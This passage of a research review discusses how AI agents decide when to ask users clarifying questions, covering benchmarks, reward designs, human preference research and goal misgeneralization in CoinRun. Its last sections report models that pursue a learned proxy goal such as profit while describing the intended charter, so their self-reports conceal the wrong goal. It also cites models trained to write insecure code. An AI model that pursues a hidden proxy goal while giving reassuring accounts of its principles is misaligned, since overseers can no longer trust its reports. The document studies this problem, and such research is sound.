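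The pattern is different on SWE-Bench Pro, where information about the goal adds 25 points even when it arrives 90% of the way through the task. This also conflicts with the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no clarification. Timing made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany, because the agents usually failed even with full information.

The length of the tasks probably explains part of this. MCP-Atlas tasks take between 6 and 20 actions, so 10% of the way through means the first or second action. An agent that chooses the wrong tools at the start has few actions left to recover, whereas an agent repairing software can often revise what it has written.

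This makes the HiL-Bench result more troubling, because an agent often has to explore before it can find a gap, and in a short task the answer may be much less useful by then. Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within their first few actions and ask about inputs before the halfway point.

Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions unprompted, in 100 sessions per model on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. For questions about goals, this conclusion relies on the other two benchmarks, because the timing of goal information had no clear effect in TheAgentCompany.

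Models that asked more often didn't perform better. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, though the models differ in other ways too.

These rates also vary between studies. When Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The two studies used different selections of tasks and set-ups. How often a model asks evidently depends a good deal on the tasks, tools and instructions it is given, so its rate in one experiment is a poor guide to how often it will ask elsewhere.

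### Training models to ask

If poor detection comes from neglect, training should improve it. Trinh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and kept back 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it also earned the share of gaps it had found. If it found three of four gaps with five questions, its reward was

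3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45.

If it asked nothing, it earned nothing.

Both versions found more gaps in the test tasks, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and solved more of the tasks. Training on either databases or code also improved the model's questions about the other, though less than training on the same kind of task did. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone, rather than a set of rules for databases or code.

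The transfer is good evidence that the model learned something general, but the test can't establish that it learned to notice what it should ask about. Every task in training and testing contained gaps, so the model never saw a task where it should ask nothing. The reward also favored asking questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. A model that had learned to assume that every task has a few gaps, and to keep asking about likely ones, could do well on this test but annoy users elsewhere with unnecessary questions.

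In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) included complete requests in the training. Their method, CIGAsk, teaches a model to answer questions about financial reports and other texts. In one example, a user asks for the amount of a company's tax losses without saying which year, and the table covers both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", learned nothing useful from the reply and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

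One part of the CIGAsk reward concerns what to ask. A separate copy of the model, which stays fixed throughout training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it).

If the reply raises this probability from 10% to 50%, the gain is log 5, or about 1.6. The method multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.48. A question that leaves the probability unchanged scores zero.

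The other part concerns when to ask, using labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly earns only the usual reward for a correct answer.

On the main test set, a trained model with 7 billion parameters asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Before this stage, the same model had trained on sample conversations that contained clarifying questions, but it never asked any. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for when to ask, the trained model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. The model therefore learned when to ask mostly from the labels.

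Roughly 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 (26%) of the 840 clear ones, so around 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. It asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, at rates of about 6% and 9%. The method also worked on two other sets of ambiguous questions, but only after Li and colleagues had trained the model again on each, so these results don't show that a habit learned on one set carries over to another. Each result comes from a single training run.

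Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, also made the model take account of what a question costs. One copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, plays a user who knows what the request means, and another plays the assistant. The assistant can answer, give several answers for different readings, or ask. Its reward is

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × words in the answer,

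where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and the prompt states the two costs, α and β. If a question should raise accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking when α is 2 but not when α is 20, which is the rule that a question should cost less than the loss it prevents.

Without training, the model responded badly to the penalty for asking, and on one of the two test sets it asked more often as the penalty rose. After training it asked less often as the penalty rose, including at penalties not used in training. On that test set it asked questions on about 40% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, averaged over low and high penalties. The best choices in hindsight would have been to ask on about 36% and 20%, so the trained model asked at close to the right rate, though not always on the right requests.

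These experiments are good evidence that models can learn to ask. But for each method, the designers had to prepare information gaps or ambiguous requests and supply a simulated user who knew the answers.

### Habits of asking that go wrong

A model learns when to ask questions from designed scenarios, so this behaviour can misgeneralize like any other learned behaviour. For example, the language model Gopher asked for the value of 6. None of its sample dialogues called for an immediate answer. Including one that did would have helped distinguish asking when necessary from always asking before answering.

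Gopher only had examples in its prompt, but reinforcement learning can leave the same ambiguity. The intended rule is roughly that an assistant should ask when it needs information it can't get any other way and a mistake would matter. If every training task contains a gap, a rule of always asking fits the tasks equally well. If designers make the gaps by deleting words, a rule of asking when a sentence reads strangely may fit too. An agent that learned that second rule would ask about cells that must be "in their cells" but not about "a specific shade of blue".

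The remedy, like moving the coin in CoinRun, is to include complete tasks that look unusual and incomplete tasks that look ordinary, so that a superficial cue no longer predicts when to ask. Stoisser and colleagues paired each ambiguous task with a complete version for testing, and similar pairs could be used in training. Developers could also keep the task variants on which an agent fails because it didn't ask a question. Pu and colleagues keep such variants when they sort theirs, and regret-based training similarly keeps the mazes where an agent could have done much better.

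Supporters of asking can reasonably reply that designers can make these scenarios easily, by removing information from any complete task. Designers know the right answer because it is the information they removed, so they don't need to settle whether a household values its coffee more than its vase. A general habit of asking could also help in thousands of tasks whose possible proxy goals nobody has listed. The transfer between databases and code gives some support to this idea.

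Even so, planted gaps are limited to those that a person or program came up with. Users can also complain about needless questions, but a user who gets a tidy analysis of the wrong column may never find out. Feedback from ordinary use could therefore push models towards asking less, even where they already ask too little.

### What would settle the dispute

Testing a model on new tasks with familiar types of gap can't show whether it has learned to notice gaps in general or only to recognize those types. A stronger test would use types that were left out of training. For example, developers could train a model on missing values and ambiguous terms, then test it on contradictions and misleading data columns. Most of the test tasks should be complete, as most are in ordinary work, and the gaps should include some that real users left by accident.

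If the trained model found nearly all the unfamiliar gaps and seldom asked about complete tasks, that would be strong evidence that the weakness is temporary. The evidence would be stronger if successive models improved on the unfamiliar types of gap without any training in asking, as GPT-5.5 may have done on HiL-Bench. If models instead kept improving on the types they had practised but missed the others, asking users would depend on designers' foresight about as much as training on discriminating scenarios does.

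Data from deployed agents could show whether this kind of result holds outside the laboratory, but counting the agents' questions wouldn't be enough. An agent that asks in 5% of its tasks may be asking often enough or far too rarely, depending on how many of the other 95% lacked information it should have asked for. Developers would have to take a random sample of tasks that an agent finished without asking, list the assumptions it made, and have the users check them.

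## Whether users can say what they want

Even if an agent notices a gap, stops in time and asks a sensible question, its user may not have a useful answer. Suppose an assistant asks the woman who is booking a restaurant for her sister's birthday what sort of atmosphere she wants. She may have a definite taste in restaurants but be unable to put it into words, or she may not have thought about atmosphere until then. The choice may also depend on a fact she doesn't know, such as whether her sister's hearing aid works well with background music.

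The right response depends on which of these is true. If she can't describe her taste, the assistant can show her photographs of three restaurants. If she has no view yet, it can help her form one, though it may influence what she decides. If she lacks a fact, rewording the question won't help, and somebody has to ask her sister. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) makes a similar point about software for creative work and sorts interaction techniques by the kind of incomplete intent they can resolve.

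Vague requests are common. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues had a language model classify 600 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and it rated more than 23% as severely under-specified. They suggest that people often can't state their goals fully, or reasonably choose not to because it takes effort and they expect the other party to fill the gaps. One user in this group asked for places to park near 72nd Street. Another wrote that a friend barely talks to them anymore and that they didn't know why. A chatbot could easily improve its answer to the first user by asking about the car, but the second user has already said they don't know the most important fact. The 23% therefore doesn't show how many requests a question could fix.

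### Preferences people can't put into words

A *tacit preference* shows in a person's choices or reactions, but the person can't state it when asked. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued more generally that people know more than they can tell. For example, we can recognize a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi added that witnesses can still communicate much of what they know about a face by picking out noses, mouths and other features from a collection of pictures. People who can't answer a question in words may therefore be able to answer it by choosing pictures.

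People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They may not notice what influenced them, or may notice it without realizing it had an effect. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

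The shoppers knew which pair they preferred but were wrong about why. Someone answering an agent's question could make the same mistake. The woman can choose between two restaurants just by reacting to them, but to say what she looks for in a restaurant, she has to explain her past choices. If her explanation is wrong, the agent may apply it to every later booking.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their data can't rule out *demand characteristics*, cues in an experiment that lead people to give the answers they think the researcher expects. For example, a shopper who denies that position mattered may be trying to seem sensible. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal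 reports are valuable when researchers combine them with other data. The same standard is reasonable for an agent, which can use a user's explanation but should check it against a few of her choices before relying on it.

### Preferences not yet formed and facts not known

Some preferences don't exist until somebody asks about them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when they need one. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a tool for revising text, summarizes his view as saying that people assemble preferences in context, influenced by the options and trade-offs they meet. This effect can be strong enough to reverse a preference. In experiments, many people would rather play a bet that will probably win a little than one that may win a lot, but they ask a higher price to sell the second. An agent that asked which bet they would rather play would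 get the opposite answer from one that asked for their selling prices.

A user's answer may then depend on how the agent asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI systems help shape preferences, because an interface directs attention towards some features and away from others. An assistant that offers a quiet restaurant and a cheap one prompts its user to weigh noise against price, though she might have cared more about the food. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites more encouraging evidence from consumer research, in which people who reflected on trade-offs stated more stable preferences. On this view, a good question can help someone form an opinion that she will still hold later.

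*AcCoRD* (2026) is a set of tests for agents that work with users. In some tasks, the user has a preference from the start but hasn't mentioned it. In others, the user forms one only after the agent brings up relevant information.

Separately, a user may know exactly what she wants but lack facts the agent needs. Pu and colleagues point out that people who assign complex work may not know which details an agent needs. In the data-analysis task with two columns named "val_1" and "val_2", a manager who wants to predict bicycle rentals may never have opened the file. If she guesses between them, the agent will be wrong about half the time and have no further reason to doubt its choice. It would do better to ask whoever recorded the data, or to give the manager a way to say that she doesn't know.

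### What questions can bring out

Users can often answer questions about what they want well enough to help. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 people in three areas: which online articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4, which gave them made-up cases to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used each person's paragraph or answers to predict those judgments.

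The researchers scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the prediction scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. The questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also accounted for how quickly the information arrived. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three areas, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the one about stolen bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less.

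This is good evidence for asking, since the people and their preferences were real. The email task shows why a written description can fail. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". In this task, predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions based on no information about the person, although the difference may be due to chance.

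Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, so there was no sign that the questions had pushed people in one direction, though opposite changes in different people could have cancelled out.

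The experiment treats a person's reaction to a concrete case as her true preference, and her earlier description as a more or less accurate report of it. This assumption is fair for articles she might read, but less obviously so for stealing bread, where she might reasonably decide on reflection that her principle was right and her reaction to one case was wrong.

### Standards that change with the examples

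Reactions can also change as people see more cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool for checking language model output. A model had extracted names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria for a good result and marked individual results as good or bad. The tool then looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

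Five of the nine wanted to add criteria or reinterpret existing ones as they went along. Two first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more results, both wanted to require only that most of it was. Another participant, unsure what to do about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Although people need criteria to grade results, they have to do some grading to find out what those criteria are.

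Even when a criterion stays the same, users can mean different things by it. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore the word "Nike" if it appeared as "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both of them the same check for the hash symbol, which suited only the second. An agent that asked either of them for a rule would have got a clear answer but could still have done the wrong thing.

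Nine people on one task can't show how common this is. But they had experience with language models, worked with real output and could take their time. Most users have fewer of these advantages when an agent interrupts them.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help people who don't yet know what they want. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific. It may start out wanting a poem about an animal, then discover that the animal should be a pet, and then that it should be a cat. It can mention only the wishes it has already discovered. The model earns a point for each new wish it helps the user discover, with a small penalty for long replies.

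Before this training, the researchers tried instructing two models to help the user discover what they wanted. Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and in drawing tasks its score for uncovering wishes fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options, and in creative writing its score rose from 35.2% to 39.0%, then reached 45.2% with the full training. Kim and colleagues designed the simulated users to struggle with open questions, so these results don't show that real people do.

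They also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, that would be 21, 20 and 18 people. Those who used the trained model also tended to be happier with their text and spent less time on it. Some said it seemed to anticipate what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming. The study therefore gives modest support to offering options, though the trained model also differed from the others in other ways.

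Only four of the 75 conversations in this study contained a real reversal of a preference the person had already settled on. People could still have settled on something else if the model had offered different options.

### Less checking after a question

If a user can't say what she wants beforehand, she can at least object when she sees the result. Asking her questions first may make her less likely to object. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions from an assistant, each offering two options with an advantage and a drawback. The other half got a recommendation straight away. Every participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

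The questions were easy to answer, and the people who answered them felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

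Part of this is desirable, because the recommendations that followed questions matched people's stated preferences, while everyone else got an option that a program picked at random. But people who were asked questions also accepted more recommendations that broke a requirement.

People were most likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in the part of the plan they had been asked about. In one case, the assistant asked someone whether she would rather install a lock herself or have it installed. It then recommended a lock that suited her answer but would take two weeks to arrive, although she needed it within one. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted recommendations with a fault in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part they hadn't been asked about.

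The evidence that questions made people worse at spotting faults is weaker. Participants described the fault in writing for 30% of the faulty recommendations after questions and 38% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The requirements were also written out on the screen, and it may be harder for people to notice that a plan goes against a preference they have never put into words.

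### Simulated users who always know the answer

Most tests of clarification avoid all these difficulties because the simulated user already has the answers. Pu and colleagues' simulated user is a language model that has the original task and the information they removed from it. It answers questions about the missing information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. Li, Wu and Meng trained CIGAsk with GPT-4o as a simulated user that was given the exact meaning of each request. Even *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), which tests whether models can uncover preferences a user hasn't stated, has GPT-4o play the user and judge the result.

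These tests can show whether a model notices a gap and asks about it, but they assume the person can answer. In Pu and colleagues' tasks with software tools, asking raised the average pass rate by 29 percentage points. If real users knew the answer only half the time and each task depended on one answer, the gain would be about 15 points. If a task depended on two such answers, users would know both only a quarter of the time.

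Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and had each of 31 language models play the customer with the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

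The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. Success rates were higher with most general-purpose models as customers than with people. They were lower with four models specially trained to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

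The answer key can also be wrong about what counts as success. People judged as successful 70.6% of the interactions that the automatic scoring counted as failures, and they judged a third of its successes to be failures or only partly successful.

But these people were playing a role too. Each had written instructions with the customer's goal and constraints, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, so they never had to work out what they wanted. The study measures how people communicate a goal they were given. Agents may do even worse with customers who haven't decided whether to fly.

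*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between 24 simulated users and real ones in coding and writing. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as invented people with different preferences, and found that it simulated human answers well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions. Simulated users may therefore be least reliable for questions about people's values.

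### Designers have tacit preferences too

Designed training scenarios seem to avoid much of this trouble. A designer doesn't have to state a general rule, because she can look at a robot approaching a vase and say what it should do. She also decides the facts of the scenario, so she can't be missing any. And she can look at a hundred cases before settling on an answer, while a user may have ten seconds to respond.

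But answers to questions can be more informative than reactions to cases. In the task about online articles, Li, Tamkin and colleagues also had some people spend five minutes labeling real articles as interesting or not. GPT-4's questions, especially the open-ended ones, led to significantly better predictions than these labels did. A sentence such as "I avoid politics" covers as many articles as hundreds of labels.

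The professionals in Shankar and colleagues' study did much the same work as designers who label training scenarios, and their standards changed as they worked. Suppose a designer labels 1,000 scenarios and changes her mind about what counts as careful after the first 200. Unless she revises those early labels, a fifth of the total will follow a rule she no longer accepts. One participant in the study made this problem worse by marking results as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Designers can follow this advice and also correct early labels before training begins.

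They can also be wrong about their own reasons, like the shoppers with the stockings. Suppose a designer objects to the robot breaking a vase and believes she objects because the vase is expensive. She then builds scenarios with cheap and expensive vases. If she is actually bothered by broken glass on the floor, she will object in both, and she may notice that price doesn't explain her reactions. But she will find the real reason only if some scenarios also vary the vase's material, and her own explanation gives her no reason to vary it.

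Systems can show users concrete cases at deployment as well as in training. *DimSteer* relies on people finding it easier to recognize what they want than to recall and describe it, and it offers writers ready-made controls for things like warmth or directness. A deployed robot could show its owner two possible routes around a vase, and an assistant could show three restaurants. Showing an example isn't always best, though. In the robot-arm study by Merker and colleagues, naming the neglected feature improved what the robot learned, while a demonstration of its mistakes did not.

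### Separating the format of a question from its timing

Comparisons between designed scenarios and questions to users usually vary both concreteness and timing. The scenario is concrete and comes before the work, while the question is often open-ended and comes during it. An experiment could separate the effects of concreteness and timing by varying each independently.

For example, researchers could recruit people who want an assistant to manage their email and assign them at random to four groups. Two groups would answer open questions, and two would choose between concrete actions, such as two drafts of the same reply. In each pair, one group would answer before the assistant starts and the other when the relevant message arrives. The questions would cover the same uncertainties and take the same amount of time, and the assistant would use all the answers in the same way. Afterwards,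 the researchers would measure how often it did what the person wanted. The results might look like these invented figures:

| | Open questions | Concrete options |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 60% | 75% |
| During the work | 65% | 80% |

In this example, concrete options add 15 percentage points whether people answer before or during the work, and answering during the work adds 5 points in either format. The usual comparison would be between designed scenarios, which offer concrete options before the work (75%), and open questions asked during it (65%). Designed scenarios would come out 10 points ahead, even though their timing is a disadvantage.

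Participants should judge the assistant's actions a week after the task, when they have seen the consequences, without being reminded of their answers. This would be a better measure of success than their satisfaction straight after the task, since Zheng and colleagues found that questions can make people more satisfied and less careful. Some of the actions should contain deliberate mistakes, to show whether participants are checking.

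The researchers should also let people say that they don't know, and repeat some questions with different options. If someone prefers a brief reply when the alternative is long, but a warm one when the alternative is cold, both answers may be true. If they reverse their choice between the same two drafts because the researchers added a third, the question has probably helped create the preference it was meant to measure.

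## Whether a model can ask about a goal it has learned wrongly

A user may know exactly what she wants and be able to say it briefly, but that doesn't help if the agent has no reason to ask her. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent that has learned to go right will keep going right when the coin is somewhere else, and it won't have a reason to ask, because its instructions are complete and it isn't unsure which action to take.

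An agent can be unsure which action serves its goal, or unsure whether it has the right goal. Most policies for when to ask users respond to doubt about actions. But an agent that has learned a proxy goal may be confident about which action to take even in scenarios where the intended goal calls for a different one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, as in CoinRun, an agent may learn the wrong goal whenever its training fits several, and may pursue that goal capably outside training. Because the agent keeps its skills, it gives a supervisor no warning, such as the hesitation or blunders that might appear if it had lost them.

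The agent might still ask in some cases. Training could leave it with a weak attraction to coins alongside a strong tendency to go right, and a misplaced coin might then make it hesitate. It might also react to an unfamiliar scene, whatever its goal. Experiments can check both possibilities.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

The most direct test is the 2024 study by Trinh and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent asked for help mostly at the far wall. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a novice on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a supervisor who knows what to do. The researchers then ran the novice on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the novice asked for help, it took the expert's action for that timestep.

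The novice never learned when to ask. Trinh and colleagues added a rule for this after training, and they tried five versions. At each step the novice gives every available action a probability and draws one of them. The rules looked at the probability of the likeliest action, the probability of the action it drew, the raw scores behind each of these two probabilities, or the entropy of the whole distribution,

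H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. With three actions at 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. With three equally likely actions, it is about 1.58 bits.

To set the thresholds, the researchers recorded these values while the novice played ordinary levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the novice asked whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of the recorded steps. They report that a threshold at a given percentile led to requests in very nearly that percentage of steps. This suggests that displaced coins did not make the novice less sure overall, because a 20% threshold should then have triggered requests in more than 20% of steps.

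Trinh and colleagues didn't penalize the agent for asking, because the burden of asking varies so much between applications, so they compared the rules at equal rates of asking. With each of the five rules, the agent earned more reward than the unaided novice, even when it asked very rarely, and no rule was significantly better than the others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre where Plaut works, summarized the paper's findings on whether asking can mitigate goal misgeneralization as "mostly yes", with substantial weaknesses in the current methods.

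The main weakness is that the novice usually asked too late. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Instead, it ran past, reached the wall and then asked repeatedly. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it was reacting to the missing reward, since levels in training always ended at the wall. A late question does little harm in CoinRun because the expert can still steer the agent back, but an agent that realizes something is wrong only after emailing fifty people can't unsend the emails.

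The researchers then tried to detect unusual scenes with Deep-SVDD, an established anomaly detection method. It learns to encode training examples so that they fit inside the smallest possible sphere. The further a new example falls from the centre, the more anomalous it counts as. One version received the game image, and another received the novice's internal features, the numbers in the next-to-last layer of its network, from which the novice computes its actions.

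Both versions did better than the five rules based on action probabilities, though the one that used the image was only barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a displaced coin is hard to detect in the image because it takes up few pixels compared with the ground, the background and the monsters. The version that used internal features asked throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

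The most important comparison is with requesting help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random requests did significantly better than the five probability rules and about as well as the detectors. They come early in the level as well as late, so the expert has a chance to steer the agent before it passes the coin.

The gain over the unaided novice is weak evidence that the agent had detected a problem with its goal, because an expert that heads for the coin will improve the results of almost any rule that consults it. A rule would have to do better than random requests made at the same rate to show that the agent had detected the problem, and none of these rules clearly did.

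### Whether the agent registers the coin

To test whether any rule for asking could have done better, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies directly on levels with displaced coins. At each step, these policies chose only whether to use the novice's action or the expert's. They aren't realistic methods, because designers who could train on those levels could simply retrain the agent, but they show how well a rule for asking could work if the deployment situations were known in advance.

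Both policies far outperformed every other rule, and they even outperformed the expert. But they asked in very different places.

| What the policy could see | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image of the game | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The novice's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy that saw the image had learned to ask about the coin, while the policy that saw the novice's features asked less often when the coin was there. The second policy tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could show it whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so asking there worked well even without any information about the coin.

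Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's features don't represent the coin. This would explain why rules based on its action probabilities or features did so poorly, because no rule can react to something missing from its input. Their conclusion also makes sense because, in the ordinary levels it trained on, the novice could earn the full reward by running to the end and avoiding obstacles, without ever locating the coin.

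The evidence for this is indirect, though. A policy that does well by detecting ledges gains little from using a faint trace of the coin, even if the features contain one. A more direct check would be to train a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from the novice's features. If the classifier failed despite plenty of training examples, the evidence would be much stronger.

Even a perfectly timed request would not have corrected the novice's goal. The expert chose the action for a single step and never conveyed that the coin was the goal. The novice didn't learn from that action either, so it would start the next level with the same tendency to go right. Trinh and colleagues list learning from the expert's actions as future work, and Plaut still says he would like someone to take it on.

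### Letting the mentor finish the level

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up study, led by Pavel Czempin (2026), that changed the kind of help the agent received. Once the agent asked, the mentor took over for the rest of the level. This suits high-stakes work, where one sign of serious doubt may be reason enough for a person to step in.

Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked the mentor when its highest action probability fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors, including Deep-SVDD and a method based on an ensemble of models, did no better than handing randomly chosen levels to the mentor from the start.

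The rule with the fixed probability is almost the same as the random rule from the earlier study. Plaut interprets it as a heuristic that an agent should ask for help when it has been working for a while without success. The chance that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t.

Suppose q is 0.2%. If the agent happens to run into the coin, it finishes in 50 steps, and it will ask in only about 10% of such levels. If it misses the coin and waits at the wall, the level can last 1,000 steps, and it will ask in about 86% of those. The rule makes most of its requests in levels that are going badly, even though it doesn't detect that they are. An agent that handed over levels at random would have to hand over 86% of the good ones to reach 86% of the bad ones.

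The rule might fail elsewhere. Plaut points out that it works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. The agent stands in an unfinished level, and the delay triggers the request. If a proxy goal leads an agent to finish the job in the wrong way, there is no delay to trigger a request. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files may finish sooner than one that deletes the right ones.

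The agent also had little room to improve. The average returns in Plaut's chart are all above 8 out of 10, so even without help the agent got the coin in more than 80% of levels, presumably because it often lay in the agent's path. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best.

### What language models say about their principles

Unlike the novice, a language model may be able to tell that it has learned the wrong goal. A model that picks ships for profit can still have read the charter it is supposed to follow and be able to answer questions about it. If it could also report that its choices depart from the charter, it would have a discrepancy to ask about.

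Baines and colleagues compared what two such models said with what they did. Both started from GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available language model, and trained on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) from documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then practised on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship. The charter and profit agreed in all of the first model's examples, but 164 of the second model's examples, or 2%, rewarded profit over the charter. Because of this small difference, the first model followed the charter in 90% of cases where it conflicted with profit, and the second in only 13%.

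The researchers then questioned both models in ordinary chat. Their multiple-choice quiz had 14 questions on each of the charter's seven clauses, such as which of two eligible crews the charter prefers. They also asked each model how it would pick a crew, to see how many of the criteria it mentioned unprompted. In a further set of questions, they checked whether the charter's rules affected its answers to unrelated problems, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses.

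In the last set of questions, the models had to choose between following a rule and making a profit. In one case, a company has cancelled on a supplier twice, and under its fairness policy that supplier should get the next order, but another supplier is cheaper. The two models gave nearly identical results on all four sets, so an interviewer could not have told from their answers which one would put profit first when picking a ship.

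Baines and colleagues also found the same mismatch within single answers when they trained a charter model by reinforcement learning and let it reason in writing before it chose. The model often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the more profitable ship. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In either case, the model chose wrongly even though its written reasoning included the relevant principle.

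These results suggest that asking a model about its values is a poor way to find a wrong goal. They are less conclusive about whether a model could ask a question of its own. The models had no user to consult, and most of the questions they were asked concerned the charter or other people's dilemmas. None of the described tests showed a model a particular route and asked it to predict its own choice. Baines and colleagues also trained most of their models only once per condition, in a deliberately simple setting.

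The training documents may also explain the reassuring answers. Both models were trained on millions of words about charter-following dispatchers, so they could describe how a dispatcher should choose. A model can repeat such a description without using any information about its own behaviour.

Models are better at describing a learned behaviour when their training contains no ready-made description of it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code. The training data never described the behaviour, but the models could describe it afterwards. One model trained to write insecure code generated the statement, "The code I write is insecure."

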